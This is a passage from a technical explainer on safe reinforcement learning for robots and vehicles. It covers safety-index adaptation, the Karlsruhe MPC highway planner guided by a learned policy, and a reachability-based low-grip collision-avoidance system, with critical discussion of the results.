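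Repeating the whole synthesis can take too long. In *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that it takes over 10 minutes for a simple vehicle whose control limits depend on its state. They start from the old proof instead. Their program inserts the new motion parameters into the matrix, finds the lowest determinant, and changes the index and the weights in small steps to raise it. When no determinant is negative, the proof holds again.

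For the loaded car, the leftover term in the identity is w(2.4k − 15) − 1, where w is the weight on both brackets. The old proof needs this term to be nonnegative, but at k = 6 and w = ⅓ it is −1.2, so the proof fails. Raising k to 7.5 with the same w brings the term to zero. Any k above 6.25 would also work if w were large enough.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm. When the motors became weaker, the arm using the old index approached a wall so fast that it had no permitted action left. With the adapted index, they found a permitted action in all 1,000 sampled states, in each of ten repetitions. When the motors became more responsive, the old index usually still worked.

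In *Safe Control of Quadruped in Varying Dynamics via Safety Index Adaptation*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a real robot. A four-legged Unitree Go2 walked past obstacles with an empty basket, then with payloads of 3.5 and 5.9 kg. The safety index adapted within seconds, whereas a full synthesis takes several minutes. Yun and colleagues report that the adapted index let the robot avoid the obstacles as the load changed.

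The researchers had measured the effect of each load beforehand, so the robot did not have to determine it. A car with an unfamiliar load would first need to estimate its new braking limit, and an error in that estimate would carry over into the proof.

The old index also stays in use until the new one is ready. Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot should stop and wait if it cannot adapt in time. Stopping is easy for a robot walking at about 1 m/s, but a car at 15 m/s covers 45 m in three seconds and would have to stop using an index that may no longer be valid.

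## Highway planning and slippery roads

A car on a motorway cannot stop while a program repairs its safety index. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, a 2023 conference paper by Johannes Fischer, Marlon Steiner and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a policy trained with a hand-made index suggests a manoeuvre, and a conventional planner computes the commands.

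### How a planner gets stuck behind a lorry

The planner uses *model predictive control* (MPC). At every time step, it measures the car's state, predicts the car's motion over the next few seconds, and searches for the best sequence of steering angles and accelerations. The car carries out only the first command in that sequence before the next search. In the Karlsruhe system, the best sequence keeps the car at close to 25 m/s and near the middle of the right-hand lane, without large or abrupt commands. Constraints keep the car away from other vehicles.

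Solving this problem exactly takes too long for a moving car. The planner therefore starts from a guessed trajectory and replaces the curved constraints with straight-line approximations around it. This gives a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly, but the solution is the best only among trajectories near the guess.

The collision constraint shows why the guess matters. The planner surrounds each vehicle with an ellipse:

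(x/a)² + (y/b)² > 1

Here x and y are the ego vehicle's position along the other vehicle's length and width. Suppose a = 8 m and b = 3 m, and the guess places the ego vehicle 10 m behind a lorry in the same lane. The straight-line version of the constraint is then x ≤ −8.2, so the ego vehicle has to stay at least 8.2 m behind the lorry at that moment, however far it moves sideways. The quadratic program therefore cannot return a plan in which the ego vehicle is alongside the lorry by then.

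If the guess instead places the car beside the lorry, 3.75 m to the left, the constraint becomes y ≥ 3.1. The car may then be anywhere along the lorry's length as long as it stays in the next lane. Both constraints are safe because they permit only positions outside the ellipse, but they lead to different manoeuvres.

Planners of this kind usually start each optimization from their previous solution, shifted by one step. A car that planned to stay behind the lorry therefore tends to remain in that local optimum, even if overtaking would be better.

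In the Karlsruhe system, the learned policy supplies the guess. The program simulates how the policy would drive over the next few seconds and builds the approximations around that trajectory. The policy has learned from whole drives, so it can change lanes early when that earns more reward later. Its trajectory only determines where the planner searches, and the planner does not have to follow it. If the simulation fails, the planner uses its shifted previous solution.

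The program does not compare the two guesses, so a poor suggestion from the policy can also move the planner away from a good plan. Solving the problem for both guesses and keeping the better plan would reduce this risk but would require a second optimisation.

Researchers have since studied learned starting points in their own right. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) also begins with a simulated run of a learned policy but improves it with a single optimisation step. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) cites work in which a network proposes several different trajectories to escape local optima in fast-changing traffic.

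### A safety index for several lanes

Fischer and colleagues trained the policy with this index:

φ(s) = (σ + d_min)ⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

With n = 1, this is the same as the braking car's index. With a higher n, the margin σ is still a distance in metres, because it is added to d_min before the sum is raised to the power n.

On a motorway, the car often approaches slower vehicles in other lanes without danger. The index used for the stopped lorry would raise a false alarm each time, as it did for the oncoming car in the left turn. The researchers therefore leave the lengthwise part of ḋ out of the index when the other vehicle is in a different lane. With the weights used for the braking car, a vehicle 20 m ahead with a closing speed of 8 m/s has an index of 35 if it is in the same lane and about −13 if it is in the next one.

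Under this rule, the index jumps from −13 to 35 in one step if the car moves into the other vehicle's lane. The control safe set condition forbids that step, but a car already drifting across the lane marking may be unable to avoid it, and its control safe set is then empty. Fischer and colleagues assume that the parameters suit the specification and say that they do not prove it. They also give no values for σ, n or k.

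The cost of each step comes directly from the control safe set condition:

c(s, u) = max{ φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0}, −0.1 }

This is the safe set actor-critic's g with a lower bound. For the braking car at 60 m and a constant 8 m/s, the bound raises the cost from −4.2 to −0.1. The researchers wanted to prevent excessive caution, because without the bound the policy could collect large negative costs by staying far from all traffic.

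PPO then trains the policy to minimise −V(s) + λ(s)Vc(s), averaged over states, as in Feasible Actor-Critic.

### Six thousand simulated drives

Fischer and colleagues tested the system in highway-env, a simulator for driving decisions, on a three-lane road. The policy observes the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each lane. The other vehicles never change lanes, and they react to the ego vehicle only once it is in their lane. They start spread over the three lanes, about 25 m apart in light traffic and about 15 m apart in dense traffic. A drive ends after 400 steps, or earlier if the ego vehicle hits something or leaves the road.

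The researchers ran 1,000 drives with each method at each traffic density. A *failure* in the table means that the car collided or left the road. The penalty measures how far the car was from its target speed and lane.

| Traffic | Method | Failures | Average speed | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Policy alone | 30.8% | 23.1 m/s | 13.4 |
| Light | MPC alone | 62.5% | 24.4 m/s | 5.1 |
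| Light | Policy and MPC | 21.5% | 24.6 m/s | 3.1 |
| Dense | Policy alone | 54.0% | 22.5 m/s | 16.4 |
| Dense | MPC alone | 78.8% | 24.8 m/s | 2.4 |
| Dense | Policy and MPC | 35.3% | 24.5 m/s | 4.0 |

In light traffic, the combination had 30 per cent fewer failures than the policy and 66 per cent fewer than MPC. It also came closest to the target speed and lane. In dense traffic, it again failed least often, but MPC alone had the lower penalty. MPC looks even better there on the paper's total return (−334 against −1,211), partly because a car can only lose reward at each step, so one that crashes early loses less.

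The differences are too large to be chance, and they support the idea that a learned guess helps. The policy with the safety index ended training with less than half the failure rate of plain PPO, but the researchers did not test MPC with guesses from plain PPO, so the results do not show how much the index contributed. The baseline is also weak, because the MPC planner fails in most light-traffic drives.

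A failure in more than one drive out of five is far from acceptable on a real motorway. The policy's simulated trajectories also came from the test simulator, which contains the rules the other vehicles follow. A real car would need to predict the traffic separately. Fischer and colleagues did not measure computing time because this forward simulation was slow. They suggest using a smaller network and a faster prediction program.

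### Swerving with little grip

The Karlsruhe planner uses a vehicle model without tyre forces, which is reasonable as long as the tyres do not slide. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system for roads where tyres slide easily.

The friction coefficient μ describes the grip between tyre and road. The paper's tests use μ = 0.3, which limits acceleration in any direction to about 0.3 × 9.81 = 2.9 m/s². This is almost the same as the braking car's limit, so stopping from 15 m/s takes 38 m. In the simulation, the centre of a stationary obstacle is at 40 m. The car and the obstacle are each treated as 5 m long, so a car that starts at 0 m has only 35 m before contact and cannot stop in time. It can still steer around the obstacle, because moving 3 m sideways takes at least 1.4 seconds,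 or 21 m of travel at 15 m/s.

Braking and steering share the available grip. If F_z is the load on a tyre and F_x its braking or driving force, the largest sideways force is:

√((μF_z)² − F_x²)

A car that brakes at 2 m/s² therefore has only about 2.2 m/s² left for steering.

Jiang and colleagues want the car to avoid the obstacle without spinning, so their original safety index φ0 combines two measures. The first treats the car and the obstacle as rectangles, which fit vehicles better than the circles used in the left-turn experiment, and is negative if there is a gap between them. When the two are parallel, it equals the smaller of 5 − |Δx| and 3 − |Δy|, where Δx and Δy are the lengthwise and sideways distances between their centres. If the car is 4 m to the side of the obstacle, the measure is −1.

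The second measure concerns stability. Let C_f and C_r be the stiffness of the front and rear tyres, the extra sideways force they produce for a little more slip. If l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of mass to the axles, L is their sum and m is the car's mass, the car is stable when:

C_f C_r L² + mv²(C_r l_r − C_f l_f) > 0

Close to the grip limit, more slip produces hardly any extra force, so the stiffness falls towards zero. If this happens at the rear first, the left-hand side becomes negative and the car starts to spin. If it happens at the front first, the left-hand side stays positive, so the car counts as stable even though it slides straight on and hardly responds to the steering. Only the collision measure can detect the danger in that case.

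The researchers scale both measures, reversing the sign of the stability measure so that low values are safe, and combine them into φ0, a smooth approximation of their maximum. φ0 is always slightly above the larger measure, so both requirements hold when φ0 ≤ 0.

### A safe set learned from 300 near-accidents

φ0 describes only the present. To look ahead, Jiang and colleagues use F, the worst future value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They call the states where F is at or below zero the *motion safety set*. Their definition also requires the car to stay safe against every disturbance within given bounds, such as an uneven surface.

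F depends on six numbers: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, and the obstacle's relative position (two numbers) and heading. Six is too many for a grid, so the researchers learn F from recorded driving. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a Changan Deepal SL03, a production car, with different starting speeds and distances. About 35 per cent of the recorded trajectories count as collisions. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the dataset to about 4.4 million steps.

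One network learns Q(s, u), the value of F when the first action is u. For each recorded step, training moves its output towards:

(1 − γ)φ0(s) + γ max{φ0(s), F(s')}

With γ = 0.99, this is close to the larger of the present value and the value of the next state, so danger at the end of a recording raises the values of the states that led to it. The discount makes learning converge, but it can also make a state count as safe when danger is far ahead. Suppose φ0 is −1 until an unavoidable collision, when it reaches 0.5. F is then slightly positive 40 steps before the collision but negative 41 steps before it, so the earlier state counts as safe.

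A second network learns F(s) from Q(s, u). In theory, F(s) is the lowest Q over all actions, but the lowest estimate may belong to an action that no driver tried and may be much too optimistic. The researchers therefore use an average that gives values of Q below the current estimate of F four times the weight of those above it. If the drivers used two actions equally often in a state, with values of −0.1 and 0.3, the result is −0.02. This is closer to the better action's value of −0.1 than the ordinary average of 0.1 is.

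This procedure loses the worst-case protection against disturbances. The definition uses the most harmful disturbance, but the network learns an average over training examples that each contain only the disturbance that occurred.

Road grip affects the learned set through the car's recorded motion and the tyre model used to calculate the stability measure. Grip is not one of the network's six inputs, so the set cannot adapt when the road's grip changes. At a friction coefficient of μ = 0.1, a car travelling at 15 m/s would need 115 m to stop, yet the network would give the same value as at μ = 0.3. Jiang and colleagues leave varying grip to future work.

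### A multiplier that reacts sooner

The learned value becomes a cost between 0 and 1:

c(s) = min{ max{F(s)/ε, 0}, 1 }

The constant ε sets how quickly the cost rises outside the motion safety set. A version of soft actor-critic trains a policy that controls only the steering, in a constrained Markov decision process with a limit of 1.0 on the expected accumulated cost. A separate controller is meant to keep the speed constant.

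All states share one multiplier λ. The program adjusts it with a *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) rule, a kind engineers use to control many machines. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) applied such a rule to the multiplier in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, after noticing that the usual update is a form of integral control. The usual update adds up past violations, so λ reacts late and oscillates.

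Let e be the measured cost minus the limit. The PID rule is:

λ = max{0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D}

I is the running sum of e, kept from falling below zero, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are the *gains*. The proportional term responds to the current violation, and the derivative term responds while the cost is still rising. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual update.

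The table shows both rules applied to the same sequence of costs, with a limit of 1.0, K_I = 0.5 and the other two gains set to 1. The cost was at its limit before the first batch.

| Batch of drives | Measured cost | λ, usual rule | λ, PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The PID penalty is highest when the violation is worst. Under the usual rule, the penalty peaks when the violation is nearly over.

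Stooke and colleagues tested the usual rule for updating the multiplier λ and saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and adding a derivative term kept the cost from overshooting its limit. Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The augmented Lagrangian damps oscillation in a similar way but changes the policy's loss, whereas the PID rule changes only the multiplier.

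The main drawback is having to choose the gains. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms add settings to tune, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that gains that suit one task rarely suit another. Their rule estimates drift in the cost and compensates for it, and they report up to 74 per cent fewer violations on standard benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues keep the PID rule but smooth the measured violation and calculate the increase in cost over several updates, which makes λ less sensitive to noise.

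### Results in simulation and on a test track

The simulated car had to pass the obstacle, return to its lane and reach the 80 m mark without leaving the road or turning too far. Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. One used the current value φ0 for the cost instead of F, and the other replaced the PID rule with the usual update.

| Method | No collision | Reached the goal | Highest F | Average steering angle |
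|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 rad |
| Cost from φ0 | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 rad |
| Usual multiplier update | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 rad |

Every version avoided the obstacle, so the learned set mainly helped the car recover afterwards. The results are averages over ten random seeds. If each seed contributed one run, the difference between 100 and 70 per cent is three runs, which could easily be chance. The full method was trained to keep the highest F low, so that measure is not an independent test.

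The researchers then ran the policy on the Deepal at about 15 m/s, on a surface with μ of roughly 0.3 and with electronic stability control switched off. They compared it with a system that plans a collision-free path and follows it with MPC.

| Measure | Learned policy | Path planner with MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak turning rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |
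| Average steering speed | 5.14°/s | 9.10°/s |
| Highest F | −0.031 | −0.022 |

Both cars avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy did so with about half the sideways speed and turning rate. This is impressive for a network that sends steering commands to a sliding car, but the paper reports only one run of each system. The average steering angle in simulation, 0.093 radians (5.3 degrees), is also larger than the peak angle on the test track, so the simulated and real manoeuvres must have differed considerably, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why.

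### How close each system comes to the one-step condition

Neither system enforces the control safe set condition when the car is driving. They also depart from it in training, in different ways.

| | Karlsruhe system | Low-grip system |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of danger | Designed index with a speed term | Worst future value, learned from recordings |
| Limit on accumulated cost | From each state | Averaged over drives |
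| Multiplier | One for each state | One for all states |
| Final command | From MPC | From the policy |
| Evidence | 6,000 simulated drives | Ten seeds and one reported comparison on a track |

The Karlsruhe cost measures whether a step satisfies the condition, but training constrains the sum of these costs. Because compliant steps can have costs as low as −0.1, ten of them can cancel a violation of 1.0, ignoring discounting. If the minimum cost and the limit were both zero, the sum could meet the limit only if practically every step complied. The safe set actor-critic avoids this problem by evaluating each step separately.

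The final command then comes from MPC, which does not use the safety index. Its collision constraints contain *slack variables*, which let a plan violate a constraint in return for a penalty. Fischer and colleagues include them so that the quadratic program always has a solution, even when the constraints conflict. This is sensible for a car that needs a command at every step, but it no longer guarantees that each plan is collision-free. Forward invariance is not guaranteed either, because nothing ensures that the executed command lies in the control safe set.

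The low-grip system penalises states outside the motion safety set but does not require F to fall at any particular rate. If the limit were zero, a car that started inside the set would have to stay there at almost every step, as the condition requires when φ = F. With a limit of 1.0, the policy would still comply if one drive in 20 spent 20 steps at full cost.

Outside the set, requiring a fixed decrease (η above zero) would often leave no permitted action. When the worst moment still lies ahead, even the best control can only hold the exact F constant, as full braking does for the stopping-distance index. Using a cost instead still lets the learner distinguish worse states from better ones.

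Jiang and colleagues chose a learned set because, in their view, hand-designed measures of the present situation miss danger that develops during a violent manoeuvre, and because exact reachability is impractical to compute for a realistic car. However, their method doesn't prove that a state inside the learned set is safe. A hand-designed index such as the Karlsruhe one is easier to inspect, and an engineer could check it against known braking limits, although Fischer and colleagues did not.

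There were enough Karlsruhe drives to estimate a failure rate to within about three percentage points, but only for simulated traffic with simple rules. The track test included real tyres and an uneven surface, but it was a single run, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the car would hit the obstacle.
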